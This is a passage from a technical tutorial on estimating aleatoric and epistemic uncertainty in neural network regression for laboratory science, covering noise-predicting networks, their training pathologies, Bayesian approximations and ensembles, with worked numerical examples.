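# Uncertainty in Neural Network Regression for Scientific Discovery: Separating Noise from Ignorance Before Acting on a Prediction

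## Noise, ignorance and the choice of the next experiment

Regression means predicting a number from a description of something, such as a compound's melting point from its structure or an alloy's strength from its recipe. A neural network does this by passing the description through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs come close to a set of known answers. Scientists have adopted these networks because a prediction takes very little time and money, while an experiment can take a week. A group with the resources to make fifty compounds can first rank a million on a computer.

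A network's predictions can be wrong for two reasons. The measurements may be noisy, so that the same sample gives different readings when measured again, or the network may have had too few relevant examples to learn from. More experiments reduce this ignorance, but they don't make the instrument less noisy. A scientist deciding what to measure next therefore wants to know how large the likely error is and which kind it is, but an ordinary network doesn't provide this information.

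### From a number to a distribution

A network with an uncertainty estimate returns a probability distribution instead of a single number. This is usually a Gaussian (bell curve), which is defined by its mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. In *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) write a measured value as y = f(x) + ε, where x lists the experimental conditions, f is the material's true response and ε is noise with mean zero. The noise includes instrument fluctuations, differences between nominally identical samples, and errors in the automated data analysis.

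The Gaussian likelihood is the probability density that such a model assigns to a value the laboratory actually measured. Training looks for the weights that make all the measured values together as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as minimising, over the training examples, the sum of

(y − μ(x))² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

If σ² is the same for every input, the noise is homoscedastic and the procedure reduces to ordinary least squares. If σ² varies with the input, the noise is heteroscedastic and the model must also predict σ².

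Some scientific problems violate the assumption that outcomes follow a bell curve. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) gives the example of systems that can settle into any of several stable states from the same starting conditions. The mean of a single Gaussian then falls between the real outcomes, possibly at a value that never occurs.

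### Laboratories that run through the night

MAMA BEAR is a robot in Keith Brown's laboratory at Boston University. It prints small plastic structures, crushes them and records how much energy each one absorbs. According to Boston University's *A Self-Driving Lab*, it has run continuously since 2021, with software using all past results to adjust each new design. The project's paper, *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, reports more than 25,000 physical experiments on shells that vary in 11 dimensions, with trillions of possible designs. Even if there were only one trillion, the robot would have tested about one in forty million, and the performance of the rest would have to be predicted.

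The method that picked those experiments is Bayesian optimisation, which Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, call the most widely used algorithm for the job. It relies on a surrogate, a cheap model that stands in for the expensive experiment. The loop runs like this:

1. Carry out a few initial experiments.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
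3. Give every candidate a score, computed from the surrogate's predicted mean and its uncertainty. The rule for the score is the acquisition function.
4. Carry out the experiment with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

The uncertainty enters at step 3 because a candidate can deserve a test for two reasons. Its predicted value may be high, or so little may be known about it that it could turn out better than anything yet measured. (The formulas that trade these off come later.)

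The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly over functions. Before any data arrive, the scientist chooses a mean function and a kernel, a formula for how strongly the responses under two sets of conditions are correlated. Conditions close to each other usually get a strong correlation, and a "length scale" sets how quickly it falls with distance. Each measurement then rules out most of the curves that do not pass near it. The remaining curves give a mean and a variance at every input, with the variance small near the data and large far from it. The variance in Wakabayashi and Otsuka's set-up describes doubt about the true response f, so an error bar for the next *reading* must also include the noise variance. Neural networks tend to replace Gaussian processes when there is a lot of data, or when the input is a molecule or a protein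 for which nobody has a good kernel, but a trained network has no such variance built in.

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes another robotic laboratory, the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes and tests powders unattended overnight, at roughly a hundred times the pace of a human researcher. In 2023 its scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. A correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. That dispute concerned measurements that had already been made. A surrogate's mistakes are harder to catch because they affect which measurements are made at all. If the surrogate wrongly ranks a candidate near the bottom with a narrow error bar, the loop is unlikely ever to run the experiment that would expose the error.

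### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that would remain even if we knew the true relation between input and output. In experiments it is mostly noise and unmeasured variation. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true relation, and it comes from limited data, an unsuitable model or imperfect training.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares someone about to toss a coin, who does not know whether it will land heads or tails, with someone who speaks no Swahili and does not know whether *kichwa* means head or tail. Each might put the odds at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would answer the Swahili question, while nothing comparable would reveal how the coin will land.

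A single measurement can involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which confuses people. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a person who measures a table repeatedly with a ruler and gets different readings because the markings never line up with the edge in quite the same way. Averaging the readings may well narrow down the table's length, provided the errors are not all in the same direction, and this reduces epistemic uncertainty. The next reading will still be exactly as noisy as the first, and that noise is aleatoric.

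Collecting more data reduces only some kinds of ignorance. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) separate four sources of epistemic uncertainty. If the dataset is too small, more data helps. If repeated training runs on the same data produce different solutions, better optimisation or averaging over several networks helps. If no setting of the weights could reproduce the true relation, the scientist needs a different model, however much data there is. If the network has to predict for conditions unlike those in its training set, the scientist needs data from the new conditions, because more data from the old ones does little.

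Whether variation counts as noise or ignorance also depends on what the laboratory records. If humidity affects a reaction but nobody logs it, its effect looks like noise. Once humidity is included in the input, a network can learn its effect, and uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric turns out to be reducible. Haußmann and colleagues allow one exception, quantum randomness such as radioactive decay, where on the standard theory no extra variable would help. The definitions are still disputed, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that "reducible" means nothing until one says which data can be collected. The working definitions above are clear enough for a laboratory whose recorded inputs and instruments are fixed.

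### From engineering risk to deep learning

The distinction developed in engineering risk analysis, which estimates how likely a structure is to fail. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, defined it in practical terms. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The distinction also mattered to them because epistemic uncertainty, unlike independent noise, can make separate events depend on one another, a point later summaries often omit. If an engineer has overestimated the strength of a type of steel, every beam of that steel is weaker than the calculation assumed, and the beams may fail together.

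Machine learning researchers adopted the idea gradually. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Senge and colleagues with using it explicitly in 2014, for medical decisions. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) made it widely used in deep learning. The paper cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the two categories and builds both into one network.

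Kendall and Gal also tested whether the epistemic estimate reflects ignorance and the aleatoric estimate reflects noise. They trained networks to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph, using a quarter, a half and then all of a dataset of 400 images. They calculated the epistemic variance from the spread of 50 predictions by the same network, each made with a different random selection of its units removed. As the training data grew, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the average aleatoric variance stayed nearly constant (0.51, 0.52, 0.49). When the network trained on all 400 images was given photographs of indoor scenes from a different dataset, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and its aleatoric variance was 0.46. The pattern is clear, but it comes from one task, and both variances are the network's own estimates, with no independent measurement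 of the noise to compare them against.

### Two candidates with the same error bar

The arithmetic behind the split is the law of total variance. Take several networks, each trained on the same data from a different random start, and let each one predict a mean and a noise variance for the same candidate. Then

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

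The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part, since it is the noise the networks predict in a reading. The variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part, since it measures how much the networks' predictions of the true value differ. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) applies this decomposition to ensembles of networks that predict molecular properties. The decomposition is mathematically exact, but the variance of the predicted means may not be a fair measure of ignorance. The example below assumes for now that it is.

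Three networks make predictions for two candidate materials, A and B, and a higher value is better.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Predicted variances | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 1.36, 1.36, 1.36 |
| Average of the means | 10 | 10 |
| Aleatoric part | 4.00 | 1.36 |
| Epistemic part | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Total variance | 4.03 | 4.03 |

For A, the means lie 0.2 below, on, and 0.2 above their average, so the squared distances are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.027. For B, the distances are 2, 0 and 2, so the squares are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. Adding the noise brings both totals to 4.03. A chart of the two predictions would show the same point with the same error bar, about 2 units either way.

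Now let the laboratory measure each candidate once. Write v for the epistemic variance and s for the noise variance, and treat the networks' disagreement as a Gaussian belief about the true value. For Gaussians, the reciprocals of the variances add: 1/v_new = 1/v + 1/s. Rearranged, this gives

v_new = v × s / (v + s)

A Gaussian process performs the same update at a point where it receives a new measurement. For B, the epistemic variance falls from 2.67 to 2.67 × 1.36 / 4.03, or about 0.90, so one experiment removes two thirds of the ignorance. For A, it is almost unchanged, going from 0.0267 to 0.0267 × 4.00 / 4.03, or 0.0265. Halving A's epistemic variance, which was already negligible, would take 150 measurements.

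If both materials give a reading of 12, the estimate for B rises from 10 to about 11.3, while the estimate for A rises only to 10.01, because a reading two units high is ordinary for a material that noisy. Before these measurements, B has about an 11% chance of having a true value above 12 and A has essentially none, even though a single reading above 12 is equally likely from either (about 16%). This difference matters in a search for a material better than 12.

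So B is the one to measure. If A's scatter is a problem, the money should go on a steadier instrument, tighter control of the synthesis, or finding the unrecorded variable that causes it. Someone who must use one specimen today, without testing it, faces the same odds with A as with B, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant in such a forced decision. The source does matter for a batch of a hundred specimens, where the dependence that worried Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen appears. The noise in A mostly averages out, so the batch average is uncertain by only about 0.26 (one standard deviation). All hundred specimens of B share the same unknown true value, so their average is uncertain by 1.64.

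A real network would produce less tidy figures. A network retrained with one more data point does not follow the Gaussian formula, and three networks are very few for estimating a variance. Dividing by two instead of three, as statisticians often do with small samples, would raise B's epistemic variance from 2.67 to 4.00. The ranking is the same either way. An acquisition function that used only the total variance of 4.03 would score A and B the same, and could easily send the robot to measure A overnight.

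## Networks that predict the noise in their data

To avoid that mistake, a surrogate has to predict how noisy each candidate's readings will be. A neural network can do this with two outputs, one for the mean μ(x) and one for the noise variance σ²(x). Nix and Weigend proposed this design in 1994. Their version used two subnetworks that shared only the input (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023, *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*), while most current versions add a second output to one shared network. In both, a function such as the exponential converts the raw variance output into a positive number.

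The training data don't include the noise variance. Often they contain only one reading per compound, so the network has to estimate the noise from how widely the readings for similar compounds scatter around its predicted mean. This works if the predicted mean is about right. Much of the research on these networks deals with what happens when it isn't.

### The loss and its gradients

For one training example, the quantity to minimise is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood from the previous section:

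L = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

The first term penalises errors, but less so where the predicted variance is large. The second term penalises large variances, so the network can't excuse every error by calling it noise. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that follow the gradient of this loss. For the mean, the gradient is

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

For the variance, the first term of the loss contributes −(y − μ)² / 2σ⁴ and the second contributes 1 / 2σ². Together they make

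∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / 2σ⁴

This is zero when σ² equals the squared residual, the residual being the gap between the reading and the predicted mean. A reasonably smooth network can't match every residual separately, so it settles near the average squared residual of each neighbourhood. That average is the noise variance if μ is correct. (If μ is off, its error enters the learned variance too, a bias that a later section examines.)

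The trouble arises because the gradient for the mean is divided by the predicted variance, σ². Suppose the network misses two readings by 1 each, and it predicts a variance of 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The gradient then has a magnitude of 100 for the first reading and 1 for the second. If the second reading really is that much noisier, this weighting is appropriate, because more precise measurements should count for more. Early in training, though, a large predicted variance may only mean that the network hasn't yet learned the curve in that region. The region then gets little weight, so the fit there stays poor, which keeps the predicted variance high.

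### A sine wave that the network takes for noise

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, produced this failure on a seemingly trivial problem. They took points from a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network that minimised the squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood, the network still hadn't fitted it after ten million. It first fitted the best straight line through the wave and widened its error bars to match, then began fitting the wave from one end. As the error there shrank, so did the predicted variance, and that part came to dominate the training. A point in the badly fitted part ended up with about a hundredth of the influence it would have had under equal weighting. Changing the optimiser didn't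 help, and no setting they tried brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the achievable value.

The error bars are wide where the network hasn't learned the curve. They may well cover the data there, so the intervals could pass a quick check. But a scientist would mistake their width for noise and perhaps buy a better instrument, even though the data are almost noise-free.

The same thing happened on a simulated robotics task, predicting how an object slides when pushed. The likelihood-trained network assigned high variance to some examples and learned little from them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions.

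Sluijterman and colleagues explain the failure in terms of local minima, solutions that no small change improves. They imagine 100 readings around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. The fitted mean can end up near 2, with a large variance for the second group, or near 5, with a large variance for the first. The likelihood is higher at 5, but a search that starts near 2 will probably stay there.

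Training can also fail in the opposite direction. If the network passes exactly through a reading, the first term of the loss vanishes and only ½ log σ² remains, which falls without limit as σ² approaches zero. Training therefore pushes the predicted variance at that point toward zero. This is a practical problem because large networks can pass through most of their training points.

### Reweighting the loss, or training the mean first

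The repair that Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1. The optimiser treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss by shrinking the factor. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

For the two readings above, which both miss by 1, the pulls are as follows.

| Loss | Pull at variance 0.01 | Pull at variance 1 | Ratio |
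|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (ordinary likelihood) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| β = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 1, the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, and with it the network learned the sine wave across a range of architectures and learning rates. On the sliding-object task, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064. Across 12 standard datasets, however, predicting the noise still made the mean somewhat less accurate. Plain squared error, which gives no variance, was best or statistically tied for best on all 12, compared with 9 for β = 1, 7 for β = 0.5 and 5 for the ordinary likelihood.

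An older fix is to hold the variance constant at first and train only the mean. According to Sluijterman and colleagues, Nix and Weigend recommended this in 1994 but didn't demonstrate its importance, and popular later methods left it out. With this warm-up, the network learned the sine wave using the ordinary likelihood. The experiments showed no substantial difference between freezing the mean after the warm-up and training both outputs together. In theory, joint training should help, because by then the predicted variance mostly reflects real noise, so more precise readings get more weight.

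Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, use separate networks for the mean and the noise variance. They train the mean network first, freeze it, and then train the variance network on the squared residuals. The square of a Gaussian error follows a Gamma distribution, so the variance network predicts the parameters of that distribution, whose mean is the noise variance.

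### Keeping the variance from harming the mean

A drawback of separate networks is that both have to learn the same basic features from scratch when the input is an image or a long RNA sequence. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) keeps a shared trunk with two small heads, one for the mean and one for the variance, and makes two changes to the gradients. The first multiplies the gradient for the mean by σ², which cancels the division by σ². The second stops the variance head's gradient before it reaches the trunk, so that it can't alter the shared features. Setting β = 1 makes only the first change.

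With both changes, the trunk and the mean head receive the same updates they would get without the variance head. Stirn and colleagues call a model faithful if its mean is no less accurate than that of the same network trained without a variance output. On 11 standard datasets, networks trained with the ordinary likelihood often weren't faithful. On a naval propulsion dataset, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary likelihood gave an error of 0.533, against 0.0247 for both the mean-only network and the faithful one. The faithful model also had the best or tied-best calibration on 8 of the 11 datasets. However, that count excludes any model with a significantly worse mean, and on the Boston housing data an excluded model had about a third of the faithful model's calibration error.

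The guarantee also limits the faithful model, because its mean can never be more accurate than the mean-only network's. In one experiment on CRISPR-Cas13, a system that destroys chosen RNA molecules, the error was 0.286 with β = 0.5 and 0.294 with the faithful model. The difference is small, but its direction is consistent with the idea that giving noisy readings less weight helps the mean.

### Two penalties instead of one

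None of these changes stops a large network from passing through its training points. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that pushes the network towards smoother functions. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, gave the mean network and the variance network separate penalties and trained them at many combinations of strengths. They minimised

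ρL + (1 − ρ)[γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights of the mean network and ‖φ‖² is the same sum for the variance network. The number ρ sets how much the data count against the penalties, and γ sets how much of the penalty falls on the mean.

With almost no penalty on the mean, the curve ran through every point and the error bars vanished. The curve went flat when most of the penalty was on the mean, and the variance network fitted all the variation as noise. The change between these extremes was abrupt, and the useful settings lay in a fairly narrow region between them. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that a search along the line ρ = 1 − γ crosses this region, so trying 20 values of each number takes 20 settings instead of 400. A longer paper, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), proves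 for an idealised version of the problem that the loss has no lower bound unless both penalties are above zero.

The 2023 experiments compared this search with the β-weighted loss over six runs per dataset. On data about the strength of concrete, the mean squared error was 0.11 for the search and 14.99 for the β-weighted loss, with a standard deviation of 28.75 between runs. The outcomes were scaled so that always guessing the average scores about 1, which means some of the β-weighted runs must have diverged. Seitzer and colleagues saw no such errors on their own concrete data, which suggests that the training set-up matters as much as the loss. The search also did poorly on housing prices, where it scored 1.22, slightly worse than guessing the average.

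Sluijterman and colleagues reached the same recommendation by a simpler argument. The right amount of smoothing depends on how smooth the true function is, and the noise level is often smoother than the mean. When they penalised the variance more heavily than the mean, the network learned the sine wave even without a warm-up, which they couldn't achieve with equal penalties. A warm-up and separate penalties are a good starting point for a laboratory fitting its first noise-predicting surrogate, since neither requires a new loss function.

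### Noise that is skewed or has several peaks

All of this assumes that the readings follow a bell curve, but many don't. For example, a reaction yield can't exceed 100%, so errors near that limit are mostly downward, and a symmetric error bar will include impossible values.

Quantile regression drops the bell curve and predicts the edges of an interval directly. The 90% quantile is the value that nine readings in ten fall below. To learn the quantile at level τ, the network outputs a number q and minimises the pinball loss:

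- τ(y − q) if the reading y is above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 per unit of error when q is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. Raising q slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit for every reading above it and adds 0.1 per unit for every reading below it. These changes balance when nine readings lie below q for each one above, which is the definition of the 90% quantile. A network that predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles gives a 90% interval that can be asymmetric. Each reading also has a fixed influence on q during training, whatever the predicted spread, so the cycle that ruined the sine wave fit can't start in the same way.

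Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025), in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, prefer this loss to the Gaussian likelihood because it is less sensitive to the starting weights and the learning rate. However, separately predicted quantiles can cross, and the estimate of an extreme quantile depends on the few readings beyond it. A 90% interval also may not contain 90% of new readings. A later section covers conformalised quantile regression, which uses held-out data to correct for this.

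An interval is also the wrong shape when the outcomes form separate clusters, as in the systems with several stable states that Guilhoto and colleagues study. Their answer is the mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994. It predicts several bell curves at once, each with a weight:

p(y | x) = α₁N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + α_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K²)

Here N(y; μ, σ²) is the height of a bell curve at y, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. For a single measured quantity and eight curves, the network has 24 outputs. As before, training minimises −log p(y | x). The spread between the curves' means reflects variation in the outcomes themselves, so more data of the same kind won't shrink it, unlike the spread between separately trained networks in the previous section.

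Guilhoto and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. In one, a particle moves under the gravity of three fixed bodies, and drag eventually brings it to one of them. Without being told to, the network assigned one curve to each body, and the weights showed which bodies the particle was likely to reach from each starting point. In another, a hidden parameter determines whether a system settles or diverges. With 50 training trajectories, the mixture network's average negative log-likelihood on new data was 86 (lower is better), against 691 for flow matching, a newer method that generates samples by gradually transforming random numbers. With 10,000 trajectories, the two performed about equally.

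The advantage can disappear sooner than that. In recovering the input of a wavy function from its output, the mixture network did better with 50 examples (2.7 against 16.7 for flow matching, where lower is better), but flow matching did better with 500 (0.12 against 0.24). The case for mixture networks is therefore strongest when data are scarce and the outcome consists of a few numbers, as in much laboratory work. The number of curves need not be chosen very precisely, since about five were enough on the wavy function and using as many as sixteen did no harm.

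### Far from the data

The loss includes only measured inputs. Suppose a network is trained on alloys annealed between 200 and 400 °C, and a scientist asks for a prediction at 800 °C. The network will output a variance, but making that variance ten times larger or smaller would not have increased any term in the loss. In the idealised analysis from 2025, Wong-Toi and colleagues show that the penalties smooth the variance most strongly where data are sparse. This suggests that the variance continues from its values at the nearest measurements, so the error bar may be narrow where the network has the least information.

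The predicted noise can also be too large. Ansari and colleagues simulated a noise-free robot arm and removed the training data for a range of angles at one joint. In that gap, their quantile networks predicted aleatoric uncertainty, which disappeared after four rounds of adding data there. A scientist who had trusted this prediction would have considered the region too noisy to be worth measuring.

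Within the range of the data, a laboratory can check the predicted σ² directly by repeating an experiment under the same recorded conditions and calculating the variance of the readings. This calculation doesn't use the network's mean, so it can't mistake a bad fit for noise. In the sine example, a network that fitted a flat line through the unfitted part would predict a variance of about 0.08, while replicates would give about 0.0001. What to repeat depends on which noise is being checked. Reading one specimen twice measures only the variation from the instrument, while making and reading a second specimen also includes variation from the synthesis.

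A variance estimated from a few replicates at a single condition is imprecise. For Gaussian noise, the standard error of an estimate from n readings is √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance, which is 100% for three readings. Pooling conditions reduces this error considerably. With three readings at each of 50 conditions, the average ratio of measured to predicted variance has a standard error of about 14% if the network's predicted variances are correct. It makes sense to include conditions where the network predicts unusually high noise, since it may simply have failed to fit those.

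Stirn and colleagues used replicates differently in their CRISPR-Cas13 work. They trained one model on the individual replicates and another on their averages, then compared the two variance outputs to isolate the noise. The result suggested that more effective RNA guides also give noisier measurements. Averaging n replicates leaves 1/n of the noise, so with three replicates, subtracting the second model's variance from the first's recovers about two thirds of the noise variance. Repeating a simulation takes only computing time, so Yi and Bessa could run enough simulations of deforming materials to estimate the true noise closely. They could then check the network's noise estimate against theirs, which is rarely possible in a laboratory.

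## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from many plausible networks

A predicted noise variance covers only the aleatoric part of the error bar. For materials A and B in the first section, the epistemic part came from disagreement among three networks, but the calculation took those networks as given. Many settings of the weights fit fifty measurements about equally well but can give very different predictions for a compound unlike those measured. The methods below search for such settings, using anywhere from one ordinary training run to hundreds of processors working in parallel.

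### A probability for every setting of the weights

In the Bayesian approach, the scientist starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w before any data arrive. It is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The data D then change these probabilities through Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the likelihood from the earlier sections, and p(w | D) is the posterior. A network with a distribution over its weights is called a Bayesian neural network. The law of total variance splits the error bar as before, but the epistemic part is now the spread of the predicted means over the whole posterior instead of over three networks.

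The likelihood contains the noise variance, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends on the noise estimate. If errors from a poor fit are counted as noise, the data constrain the network's weights too weakly and the posterior is too wide.

We can't compute this posterior exactly for a realistic network. The denominator p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and it has no closed-form solution because the network's output is a nonlinear function of the weights. Approximating the integral on a grid with only ten values for each of 1,000 weights would mean evaluating 10^1000 networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways to approximate the posterior, by drawing samples from it or by fitting a simpler distribution to it.

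### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the sampling method that comes closest to the ideal. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion in many small steps, using the gradient as the slope. It then either moves to the final position or stays at the old one, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. This probability depends on the posterior only through a ratio, so p(D) cancels. After enough repetitions, the recorded positions are draws from the true posterior, and each draw is a complete network.

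The small steps require a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the method on image and text classifiers using 512 specialised processors. One sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Larger steps save time but make the simulation less accurate. When the researchers raised the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%.

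Separate runs reached noticeably different values for some weights, but their predictions mostly agreed. By a standard convergence test, about 91% of the predicted probabilities for images and 98% of those for film reviews were nearly the same across runs. This makes sense because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. A sampler therefore doesn't have to visit every setting of the weights to estimate the error bar correctly.

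Laboratory surrogates are much smaller. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Their surrogates had three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 35,000 weights for ten inputs. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to recover an equation's parameters from sparse and noisy data.

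Even very good sampling doesn't guarantee good predictions in new conditions. Izmailov's networks predicted better than deep ensembles on data like their training set, but surprisingly badly under distribution shift. The posterior is only correct relative to the chosen prior and architecture, which may be unsuitable.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a related method that needs less computation. It computes each gradient from a small batch of data and adds random noise to every training step. The weights keep moving among good solutions, and the algorithm saves snapshots of them. It skips the accept-or-reject step, so its samples are biased, but it needs only about one training run.

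### A separate bell curve for each weight

Mean-field variational inference fits a simple distribution q(w) to the posterior. It gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of the others, so training adjusts a mean and a width for every weight, twice as many numbers as usual. The objective to maximise is

average of log p(D | w) over q − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term favors weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. To make a prediction, the scientist draws perhaps 50 sets of weights from q and runs the network once with each.

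The approximation's main weakness is that it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent fit gives each a variance of 0.19. If a prediction depends on their sum, the approximation gives a variance of 0.38, a tenth of the true value of 3.8. If it depends on their difference, the approximation still gives 0.38, but the true variance is 0.2. The error bar can therefore be too narrow or too wide, and it is most overconfident about the combinations of weights that the data constrain least. The approximation also usually describes only one peak of a posterior that has many.

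### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units at each training step and was originally meant to stop networks from fitting their data too closely. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on during prediction can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. The scientist trains one network and measures the spread of its repeated predictions for the same input, as Kendall and Gal did with their photographs.

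Part of that variance comes from the dropout rate, which the scientist chose. Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts wx. If dropout removes the weight 10% of the time and divides it by 0.9 otherwise, to keep the average the same, the variance of the prediction is about 0.11w²x², regardless of how many readings the model has seen. A larger network can reduce its variance by learning to rely on many units, which may be why Kendall and Gal's estimates fell as they added data. But the method doesn't ensure that the variance falls at the right rate.

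Dropout can also make the mean prediction less accurate. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian machine learning with uncertainty disentanglement for material modeling and design*, Yi (2026) tested dropout on estimating a chair's angle from an image, using test images that resembled the training images. Dropout's average error was 12.6, compared with 0.4 for a deep ensemble, and its intervals meant to cover 90% of the answers covered 64%.

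### Deep ensembles and bootstrap ensembles

The three networks used to evaluate materials A and B formed a deep ensemble, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. Scientists often train five networks, each with different random initial weights and a different data order.

Networks trained from different random initializations reach different solutions. Training forces their predictions to agree near the data, but not further away. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles of such networks gave predictions closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than variational inference did, even though ensembles seem less rigorous. One explanation is that each member can settle on a different peak of the posterior.

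Five networks give a rough estimate. By the formula used for replicates in the previous section, the standard error of their variance is 71% of its true value, and with 20 networks it is still 32%. And nothing makes the members disagree where they should. Networks with the same architecture may extrapolate in the same way, and their agreement then looks like knowledge. (A later section covers proofs that the spread can miss part of the epistemic uncertainty.)

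The members of a deep ensemble also all train on the same data, so their spread leaves out how much the predictions would change if the laboratory had made different measurements. A bootstrap ensemble includes this variation by training each member on a new dataset of the same size, drawn at random from the original with replacement. Each new dataset omits about 37% of the original readings, which is a serious loss when there are only thirty.

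Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided losing readings by giving every example a random positive weight in the loss instead. They compared the spread caused by the random start and data order (the training component) with the spread caused by the reweighted data (the data component). For most tasks, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets, or 625 in all. The table gives the data component as a fraction of the training component.

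| Task | Training examples | Data component relative to training component |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 |

An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 84% to 98% of the training component. The smallest dataset had the largest data component, which gives a laboratory with a hundred measurements reason to try the bootstrap. However, all four tasks are classification, and they differ in much more than size.

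If the existing data are compatible with both a strong and a weak alloy, a laboratory has to measure the alloy to find out which it is. Training more networks gives a steadier average but doesn't resolve that question. Jain and Bates's suggestion that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data is therefore poor advice for a laboratory choosing experiments.

### Adding a random function that training can't change

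Resampling can underestimate uncertainty when all the observed outcomes are the same. Suppose the first twenty catalysts a laboratory tests all show zero activity. Every resampled dataset then contains only zero outcomes, so every network can learn to predict zero everywhere. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty is almost zero, even for catalysts of a completely different kind.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed a remedy in 2018, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Member k of the ensemble predicts

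g_k(x) + βp_k(x)

where p_k is a network with random weights that stay fixed, g_k is a trainable network, and β sets the size of the random part. Training adjusts g_k until the sum fits the data. At the twenty tested catalysts, g_k has to cancel βp_k, so all the members predict about zero. For very different catalysts, nothing requires this cancellation, and since each member has its own random function, the predictions spread out.

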